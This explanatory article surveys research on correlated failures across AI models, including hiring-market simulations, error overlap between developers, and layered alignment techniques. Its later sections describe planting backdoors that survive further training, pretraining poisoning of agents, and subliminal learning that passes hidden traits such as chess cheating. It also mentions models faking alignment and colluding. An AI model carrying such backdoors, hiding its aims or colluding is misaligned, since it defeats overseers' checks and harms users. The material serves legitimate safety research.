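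Bommasani and colleagues first tested shared training data, using records that included German credit contracts and American census responses. They trained small models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate random sample of the same size. Error rates were nearly identical, so an ordinary accuracy test could not have distinguished the two arrangements. With some exceptions, however, the models that shared records failed the same people more often, though the difference shrank as the samples grew. The overlap was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit of average results by race could miss a person whom every system fails.

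The results for shared base models were less clear. Bommasani and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of images and captions, to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. They expected models built on CLIP to fail on the same people more often than models trained from scratch, but the opposite happened. They suggest that the models trained from scratch had learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training kept the models built on it from doing so. Because the models trained from scratch also shared an architecture and training photographs, the experiment can't show how unrelated models would have performed.

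Among models built on the same base, failures overlapped more when the team left the base unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when it retrained all the weights. But in tests on text, a method that kept 99.92% of the base's weights produced about as much overlap as retraining everything. Harvey kept all of K3's original weights when it trained Tenet, but the text results suggest that the proportion of weights two derivatives keep may be a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

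### A hiring market with twenty models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with systems more like those employers might now use. Twenty language models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions. The team then simulated markets of up to 20 firms, all hiring for the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

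If the firms had decided independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. In the simulation, about 20% of applicants got none. An applicant to only five or six independent firms would have faced about the same risk (0.75⁵ is 24% and 0.75⁶ is 18%), so the other 14 or 15 firms gave applicants very little extra protection.

Part of this overlap is desirable. Twenty perfect recruiters filling the same job would interview the same 25% of applicants and reject the rest, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the résumés may have been a poor fit. The 20% figure therefore measures agreement, only some of which is error. Still, the simulation shows that a market with 20 different models can offer applicants far fewer than 20 real chances. Exclusion was slightly higher when every firm used models from one developer, or when the firms used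 only recent models from the five developers, and much higher when they all used a single model.

### The reply that applicants may be better off

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) argues that counting interviews ignores what happens afterwards. An applicant can accept only one job, and a firm that is turned down can offer the job to someone else. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 people apply for 500 openings at 25 firms. Five hundred of them get jobs whether or not the firms share an algorithm, so sharing changes only who gets hired and where.

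If all firms use the same algorithm, an applicant who scores well enough for one firm scores well enough for all and can pick a favourite. In the theoretical model, everyone hired under such a monoculture gets their first choice. When firms judge independently, many applicants have to settle for whichever firm happened to rate them highly. Applicants are therefore better off on average under a monoculture.

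The firms are worse off under a monoculture, because independent judgement gives a strong candidate many chances to impress someone. With enough firms judging independently, almost all the best candidates get hired somewhere, even if each firm's judgement is poor. If a shared algorithm underrates a strong candidate, every firm rejects that person. Some strong candidates therefore have a worse chance of getting any job under a monoculture, though a better chance of getting their favourite one.

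Kim and colleagues' simulations of markets with 60 applicants and 30 jobs supported these predictions. Applicants who got jobs did best, by their own preferences, when all the firms used one model. A single model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from the five developers. A random mixture was more diverse, but accuracy mattered more than variety in that test.

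*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also doubts that monoculture increases the risk of being excluded from every opportunity, and warns against quick comparisons with farming. These are good objections when the number of places is fixed, but many AI systems don't distribute places. If every bank's fraud filter misses the same fraud, nobody gets a better match in return. Peng and Garg also say that their results don't address whether a shared algorithm could spread one bias, such as a racial bias, across a whole market.

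### Design diversity in aircraft and nuclear plants

Engineers have long used a version of the remedy that Geer and colleagues recommended. In design diversity, they use differently built systems for the same function so that one fault does not defeat them all. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, explains that Airbus airliners with electronic flight controls carry two types of flight-control computer. On the A380, the primary and secondary computers have different processors and software generated with different tools. The secondary computers also work from a separate, simpler specification, which makes them more robust. Airbus added this protection on top of a very strict development process, although aviation rules did not clearly require it.

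On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both computers of one type stopped working, apparently because of a component fitted in one batch. Traverse and colleagues cite the flight as one of two cases in which the second type of computer helped to keep the system available.

Airbus also learned that separate teams don't guarantee separate designs. It originally let the two computer teams choose their components independently. As the number of suppliers fell, the teams became more likely to pick the same parts by accident, so Airbus now has them agree to use different ones. Similarly, a company that buys AI products from Harvey and Cognition because they are independent vendors would get Kimi K3 from both.

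American nuclear regulators have worried about simultaneous failures since at least 1969, when they asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for this risk. Current guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers hidden design defects in digital safety systems. These systems are usually too complex to test fully, and a rare condition could trigger the same defect in every backup. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) identifies three sources of vulnerability: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unnoticed connections. Three AI agents that run on copies of one model and read the same web page would have all three if nobody had noticed the shared page.

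The NRC requires a diverse backup only when a potential common failure poses a significant risk and no other measure is adequate. Its *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires an applicant to analyse each potential common failure. The applicant can try to show that it has prevented the failure, limited its effects or found the risk insignificant. A diverse backup can do the same job or a different one, and it can be manual, but the applicant must document why the same fault is unlikely to affect it. Operators must also normally have independent controls and displays for critical safety functions.

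This policy would suit AI well because it concentrates the effort of adding diversity on preventing the most dangerous failures. It also allows a backup that is not a computer. Someone buying AI could often get more independence from a fixed rule or a human check than from another language model. Separately written programs can still contain the same mistakes, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues that adding models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures.

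### When agreement is misleading

Companies increasingly build groups of AI agents that check or vote on each other's work. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, listed "monoculture collapse" among the main ways such groups fail. The institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains why the problem is hard to notice. If agents share a blind spot, they may all confidently give the same wrong answer, and a supervisor who sees them agree will assume the checks have worked.

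The example in the first section has a 3% shock and a 10% separate failure rate. If agents that all fail give the same wrong answer, unanimous answers from three agents are wrong about 4.2% of the time, compared with 0.3% if their failures were fully independent. With ten agents, unanimous answers are wrong about 8% of the time. At least one of the ten will usually make a separate mistake, so unanimity is rarer and the shared fault accounts for a larger share of it.

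Gradient Institute therefore advises organisations to treat unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in new or ambiguous situations. It recommends varying the base models, training methods and prompts, and adding human review or rule-based checks, though it accepts that this may make individual agents less consistent or efficient. Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem, because agents can also copy each other. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias and treat it as separate from monoculture collapse. It could affect even agents from unrelated developers if each reads the others' answers before giving its own.

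### Safety techniques that fail in the same conditions

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the argument from AI systems to the techniques developers use to make them safe. Many researchers expect no single technique to be reliable enough, so they favour several layers of protection. Ten independent layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in only one of 10 billion cases. If all ten fail in exactly the same conditions, the total risk stays at 10%, ten times the risk of a single layer that fails 1% of the time.

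Dung and Mai examined seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. These conditions include developers refusing to accept a technique's cost or loss of performance, sudden jumps in AI capability, a model pretending to be aligned during training, collusion between AI systems, and tasks that are as hard to evaluate as to perform.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that defeat it, out of seven |
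|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust concepts such as honesty inside the network | 2 |
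| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A human splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do | 2 |

The three techniques at the top of the table are cheap and fit easily into current training, but each of five conditions defeats all three. Dung and Mai attribute much of this overlap to the standard training process that all three rely on. A developer could therefore use all three and still have little protection if, for example, a model learned early in training to hide its aims. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only one condition defeats both. It occurs when a model behaves well in training but applies what it learned in dangerous ways elsewhere, and it defeats every technique except Scientist AI.

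These counts come from reasoning about each technique, not from experiments, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable. For example, iterated amplification is marked in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. The table also gives every condition equal weight, although developers' unwillingness to pay for a technique could prevent its use entirely.

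Their advice on research priorities depends less on the exact counts. They suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the others. Suppose a developer already has a layer that fails 10% of the time. Adding a layer that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first one also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding an independent layer that fails 20% of the time reduces that chance to 2%.

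## Whether errors follow developer and architecture lines

Overseeing AI systems by group and diversifying across groups both work best if faults tend to stay within a group. Sceptics argue that a developer's name, often all a buyer can see, is a poor guide to which systems will fail together, because rivals train on similar data with similar methods. Tieman and Markou (2026) warn in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that "organisational labels need not imply behavioural independence".

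If the sceptics are right, models from different developers should often make the same mistakes, and models from the same developer only slightly more often.

### Similar answers from rival developers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, provided the best-known evidence that rival models give similar answers. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto or describing a product, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Software then scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers would score 1.

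The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model, also from China, but almost as high, 0.81, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average, though they could all have come from one model if each had its own distinct style.

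Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they scored the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median score was 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues found between rival models. Some repetition remains, since about 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. But that test compared answers from the same model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that rivals converge. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret, since it would be about 22 if answers gave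 no sign of which model wrote them.

Neither team has a usable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They found that about 80% of the metaphors for time from 15 recent models involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have learned the comparison from people.

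Similar writing is a poor sign that models share errors, so finding out whether they fail together requires questions with right answers. Tieman and Markou measured how often 38 models gave the same wrong answers on ten sets of test questions, using a score on which 0 means no more often than chance. The average score was 0.14 both for the pairs whose open-ended answers were closest in meaning and for the pairs whose answers were furthest apart.

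### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues, who ran the simulated hiring market with twenty models, also studied errors on a larger scale using two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the team counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They used regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant, to see which pairs matched most often.

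| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Rate if models chose wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same architecture label | +7.6 points | not measured |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

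These results support both of the sceptics' predictions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two otherwise average models with different developers and different architecture labels gave the same wrong answer on 39.8% of the questions they both got wrong, about three times the chance rate. Sharing a developer raised this only to 46.4%. On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than the developer. Two average models from the same developer matched on about 62% of their joint errors, while two models from different developers matched on about 74% if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average.

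The résumé scores showed the same pattern. Kim and colleagues defined a model's error as the difference between its score and a human's, and errors correlated at about 0.65 between models from different developers. Sharing a developer raised the correlation by only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human scores. If a person scored a good résumé too low, every model that scored it correctly would appear to make the same error.

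The architecture result is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues identified architectures by a label that names the software class for running each model, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM. Most models with the Qwen2 label in their list are Alibaba's own Qwen models or other people's adaptations of them, so they often share weights as well as a design. But the Llama label, named after Meta's models, also covers Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and an early DeepSeek model, which those organisations trained themselves. The 7.6 points therefore combine the effects of lineage and design, and the study has no separate measure of lineage to separate them.

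The developer result may partly reflect shared lineage. In the Hugging Face set, some individuals contributed up to five adapted models each, and several of them adapted the same base model repeatedly. The effect of a shared developer, apart from shared weights, could therefore be smaller than 6.6 points.

Some pairs of models from different developers made very similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. By comparison, two closely related Llama models from Meta matched on 97%. A buyer who relied on developers' names would have treated the Google and Writer models as independent, although their answers suggest that they were almost the same system.

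### Allowing for accuracy

Kim and colleagues' main measure covers only the questions that both models get wrong, so it doesn't show how many such questions there are. Counting all agreements creates a different problem, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to deal with this:

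CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and each question has n options, it is

a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) ÷ (n − 1)

The first part covers questions that both models get right. The second covers questions that both get wrong in the same way, assuming that each wrong option is equally tempting. Take two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. By chance, they would agree on

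0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.653

or 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 76%, then

CAPA = (0.76 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.31

The maximum score is 1. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

CAPA counts two models as disagreeing when they give different wrong answers. Suppose the two models in the example are both right on 70% of questions and both wrong on 10%. If they choose the same wrong option on 6% of questions, they agree on 76% and score 0.31. If they never choose the same wrong option, they agree on only 70% and score 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model is right or wrong, so it gives 0.38 in both cases. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. If one model is split 51–49 between two options and the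 other 49–51, CAPA counts them as agreeing about half the time, although their top choices differ.

Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. The trend toward similar mistakes fits Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy, and it gives reason to doubt that better models will also be more independent.

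But the trend could also come from the test questions. As models improve, they make fewer separate mistakes, so a larger share of their remaining errors comes from questions with a faulty answer key or a wrong option that is nearly right. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, and the key is wrong for 20 of them. Two models choose the truly correct answer to those 20 and are marked wrong, and their other errors are independent. If both score 60% on the test, their CAPA is 0.04. If both score 95%, it is 0.39, even though their other errors are still independent. This example doesn't show that faulty keys caused the trend, but a rising CAPA alone can't establish that developers' models are becoming more alike.

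### Comparing pairs within and across families

Comparing pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families is a fairer test of the labels, because all the pairs are then scored on the same hard questions with the same faulty answer keys.

Chen made this comparison with 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7. The modest gap mentioned earlier was narrower on the harder questions. It also rests on just nine within-family pairs out of 105, because only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had more than one model in the pool, with three each. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a wider gap among 17 models that answer questions about images. Software that grouped those models using only their errors partly recovered the families.

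The last column below shows how often two models with these correlations would both be wrong if each were wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions.

| Test | Pair | Error correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed subjects | Same family | 0.528 | 5.8% |
| | Different families | 0.459 | 5.1% |
| Chen, harder questions | Same family | 0.402 | 4.6% |
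| | Different families | 0.380 | 4.4% |
| *Hidden Clones*, images | Same family | 0.67 | 7.0% |
| | Different families | 0.53 | 5.8% |

Switching to another family would therefore prevent some joint failures, but most would remain.

Other tests found no clear family effect. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high had an error of +1. Two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure, but it was still about 0.65 after the researchers limited their influence. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other pairs.

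*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model with 27 billion weights had the most similar errors of any pair it compared, more similar than those of that Qwen model and a smaller one from the same family. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models of similar size make more similar errors. A small and a large model from one developer may therefore differ more in their errors than two large models from competitors.

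### Forecasts from three developers

Multiple-choice tests are far removed from many real uses of AI, so evidence from forecasting is also useful. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events, using resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a 70% forecast for an event that did not happen had an error of +0.7.

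The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and each model's errors correlated at about 0.75 with Gemini's, for an average of 0.77. Some of the models might have seen the outcomes in their training data, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with great confidence, and the average barely changed, at 0.78. Spiro cites earlier research in which human forecasters' errors typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

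This conclusion is too strong, because part of the correlation comes from the way Spiro defines an error. Suppose two forecasters predict fair coin tosses and both say 50% every time. Each has an error of −0.5 on heads and +0.5 on tails, so their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, even though both gave the best possible forecast. Real events are also partly unpredictable, and a surprising outcome gives every sensible forecaster an error in the same direction. The human figures don't solve this problem, because they come from other research, not from the same 568 questions.

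However, unpredictable events can't be the whole explanation. The Metaculus community forecast the same questions much better, with a Brier score (the average squared error) of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three models. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. But the human forecasters could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models received only its title and background. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore reflect missing information, which would affect any forecaster in the same position.

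### How hard questions can make unrelated models look related

The coin tosses are an extreme case of item difficulty, which can produce a sizeable correlation by itself. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, so that each model gets 5% of them wrong, and half are hard, so that each gets 45% wrong. Each model is wrong on 25% of questions overall. If their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on 0.25% of the easy questions and 20.25% of the hard ones, or 10.25% overall. The pairwise error correlation is

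(0.1025 − 0.25²) ÷ (0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.21

The common shock in the earlier three-system example produced the same correlation, but here the models share no fault.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan tested how much this matters. They reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates the chance that a given model answers a given question correctly:

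Pr(correct) = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy or hard the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. The team applied the formula to each answer option separately, so it also accounts for wrong options that most models tend to choose. They then subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones and checked whether the differences were still correlated between two models.

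As in earlier studies, models' errors were strongly correlated when every question was treated as equally hard. Most of the correlation disappeared once difficulty was allowed to vary, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Much of the apparent similarity between models could therefore come from differences in how hard the questions are.

Their second experiment shows why this result is not conclusive. The method has no independent measure of difficulty, so it treats a question as hard if most of the models in the set get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When the team analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, those models appeared almost uncorrelated, even though they probably share data and training methods. Correlations between them emerged as the team added models from other developers that could answer some of the questions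 OpenAI's models missed.

The team found the same effect in models they had built themselves. They trained 40 random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The forests did not appear correlated when analysed alone, and their similarity emerged only when the team added other kinds of model. An inspector who compares only closely related models can miss their similarity for the same reason.

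On HELM, a single scale of ability described the models well. This could mean that they share little beyond ability, or that the set isn't varied enough to reveal what they share. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, by contrast, the models formed two clusters, which broadly followed contributors, model families and development methods rather than overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. This is some of the best evidence that origin matters, but it comes from the leaderboard with many adaptations of a few open base models. Labels may therefore be more useful for recognising derivatives of one base than for comparing the main models of rival labs.

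Jo, Garg and Raghavan also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as an innocent explanation before looking at the data. The team advises including a varied set of models, trying several reasonable baselines and investigating if the results differ.

### How often models fail together, and why

Much of the disagreement in this research comes from confusing how often systems fail together with why they do. Adjusting for difficulty helps explain shared failures but gives a misleading picture of how often they occur.

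Suppose a hospital uses two models to check prescriptions, and both miss the same dangerous interaction in 3% of cases. Patients face the same risk whether the models inherited a fault from a common base, learned the same error from the internet or found those cases unusually hard. An analyst who removed the hard cases and reported that the models were independent would give the hospital a false sense of security. To estimate its risk, the hospital needs the unadjusted rate at which both models fail on its own cases, because a public test may have a quite different mix of easy and hard cases.

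The right remedy for the hospital depends on the cause. Switching to an unrelated model should remove an inherited fault, but not necessarily a mistake repeated across the internet, because another developer's model may well have learned it too. If the cases are hard because the records leave out the patient's other medicines, better records would help more than any new model. If the answer key is wrong, the models may not have failed.

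There is still little evidence on the causes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may have common sources of data or may have trained on other models' outputs, but did not test either explanation. Spiro adds two possible causes, similar training on human feedback and the basic network design that all three forecasting models use. Models may also have learned human biases. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community tended to overestimate or underestimate events on largely the same topics as the models did (a correlation of 0.87), but this comparison covers only five topics.

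Fortuna and Bertalanič came closer to isolating a cause. All 15 of their models overestimated small numbers and underestimated large ones, with the typical crossover at about 2 million. A model within the range they found might estimate 16,000 when the true figure is 2,000, and 250 million when it is 2 billion. Difficulty alone could explain large errors, but not why every model errs in the same direction. But this pattern accounted for only about 17% of the error a model repeated each time it answered the same question. The researchers also checked the answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible mistakes, but removing them made little difference. Most of the overlap between models remains unexplained, and the researchers say that shared knowledge from similar text and the way the questions were constructed could both contribute.

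Even without knowing the cause, a buyer can look for better warning signs than a developer's name. Tieman and Markou tried file compression, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. If two models' answers compress unusually well together, the models probably share habits of expression, whatever the answers mean. They compressed answers to open-ended requests, adjusted for how often each character appeared, and compared the results with errors on the ten separate tests. The score for shared wrong answers was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among those with the least similar.

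The method needs only a model's outputs, so a buyer could apply it to products whose vendors won't name the base model. But the link was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning. The score also corrects for tempting wrong answers but not for hard questions that most models get wrong. Compression could still help a buyer decide which pairs of models to test first.

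## Whether hidden flaws pass from one model to its descendants

Test scores show how often models make ordinary errors and how far those errors overlap, but they may not reveal a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances. Fear of such flaws helped prompt the November 2026 report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. When the inquiry began in April, John Moolenaar, one of the two Republican chairs, claimed that these models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In their foreword, the chairs warn that companies can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products, which then carry the original's training and behaviour without disclosing its origin.

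The investigators examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Airbnb keeps its models on American servers. The committees accept that this makes user data much less likely to go straight to China, but it does not remove a flaw in the weights.

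Whether the chairs are right about inheritance depends on how a flaw would pass from one model to another. It could pass through copied weights, text that one model writes for another, web pages that several developers use as training data, or a training method that they all use.

### Copied weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are a good test of inheritance because researchers can plant one, train the model further on clean data and count how often the trigger still works.

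How well backdoors survive further training varies a lot. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that after training on thousands of clean examples, a backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on one test of AI agents and every time on another. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a different backdoor's success rate fell to about 40% after the team retrained the model for an unrelated task. The retrained model scored 91.55% on that task, against 91.68% for a model with a clean base, so a vendor that tested only task performance would not have noticed the backdoor.

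Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted harmful text earlier, during pretraining. They trained three sizes of model from scratch, with planted text making up 0.1% of the general training data, and then turned each model into an agent using only clean data. They gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted a prompt as a success if the agent took the harmful action at least once.

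| Model size (weights) | Success with one type of trigger | Success with another type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Because these figures allow 32 tries, they overstate the risk from a single encounter. An agent with an independent 8% chance of taking the action on each try would have a 93% chance of taking it at least once in 32. Still, the backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. Without the trigger, the agents almost never took the action, and the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

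Lineage is the right grouping for this kind of flaw. A backdoor in Kimi K3's weights could reach both Harvey's Tenet and Cognition's SWE-2 without either vendor adding it. Architecture would be a poor guide. Hu and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3 design, but their backdoor came from data they added themselves, so Alibaba's own Qwen3 models don't have it.

One bad base model could affect many products. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 98,436 of 109,211 models back to 161 bases, an average of about 600 descendants each. But known cases of inheritance are rare so far. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable, of which 3,765 named a parent model. Only 57 of those parents, or 1.5%, were also flagged. That count would not include a parent whose flaw nobody has found, which is the case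 that worries the committees most.

### Text written by another model

Distillation obviously passes on habits that are visible in the teacher's writing. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered that it can also pass on traits that are not visible there at all, and *Nature* published their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026. They call the effect subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure:

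1. Researchers give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher produces unrelated data, such as continuations of lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait, openly or subtly.
4. Researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on what remains. This copy is the student.
5. They train another copy, the control, on data from a model without the trait.
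6. They ask both copies neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

With GPT-4.1, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% without this training, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026). Teachers also passed on harmful tendencies, and some students called for violence or crime, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

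Better filtering probably wouldn't solve the problem. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a panda-loving teacher model from ordinary numbers. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models, as when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. To explain this, Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

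A simplified version shows why. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, let g list how much the model's output changes when each weight rises slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·δ, which is each weight's change multiplied by its effect, all added up. A training step that narrows this gap changes the student's weights by

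η × (g·δ) × g

where η is a small step size. Multiplying that step by δ shows whether it goes the teacher's way:

η × (g·δ)²

A square is never negative, so no input can push the student in the opposite direction. Suppose the network has two weights and the trait came from raising the first by 1, so δ = (1, 0). An input with g = (2, 1) changes the student's weights by η × (4, 2), and one with g = (−3, 1) changes them by η × (9, −3). The first weight rises both times, even though raising it has opposite effects on the two outputs.

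If the student starts from different weights, the squared term disappears. The gap between the two outputs then includes every other difference between the models, and the student's g no longer matches the teacher's, so a step can move the student toward the trait or away from it. The theorem concerns small changes, and it gives the direction of movement but not how much of the trait the student will acquire.

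Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the related behaviour. But the same direction doesn't mean the same thing in another network. When the team shifted the internal activity of OLMo, an unrelated model, in OLMo's own direction for a trait, OLMo became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had produced with that trait.

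*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits more worrying than a love of owls. The team gave a Qwen teacher a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on numbers it generated answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of the others. In another test, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. All these students had the same base model as their teachers. When the team tried to pass a letter-counting skill from Qwen to Nemotron, which has a different base, the student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%).

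These experiments gave the students more help than an outsider copying a chatbot's answers would get. In the main French test and the chess test, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, as well as from the tokens it chose. When students learned from the chosen tokens alone, the French backdoor needed 50 times as much data and never exceeded 17%.

### Replications and exceptions

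Subliminal learning is real, but it varies by model and by the preference being passed on. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen and, more weakly, in Gemma, but found almost nothing in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. In Qwen, training on number lists from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump raised mentions of him from 0.06% to about 78%. Yet Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals.

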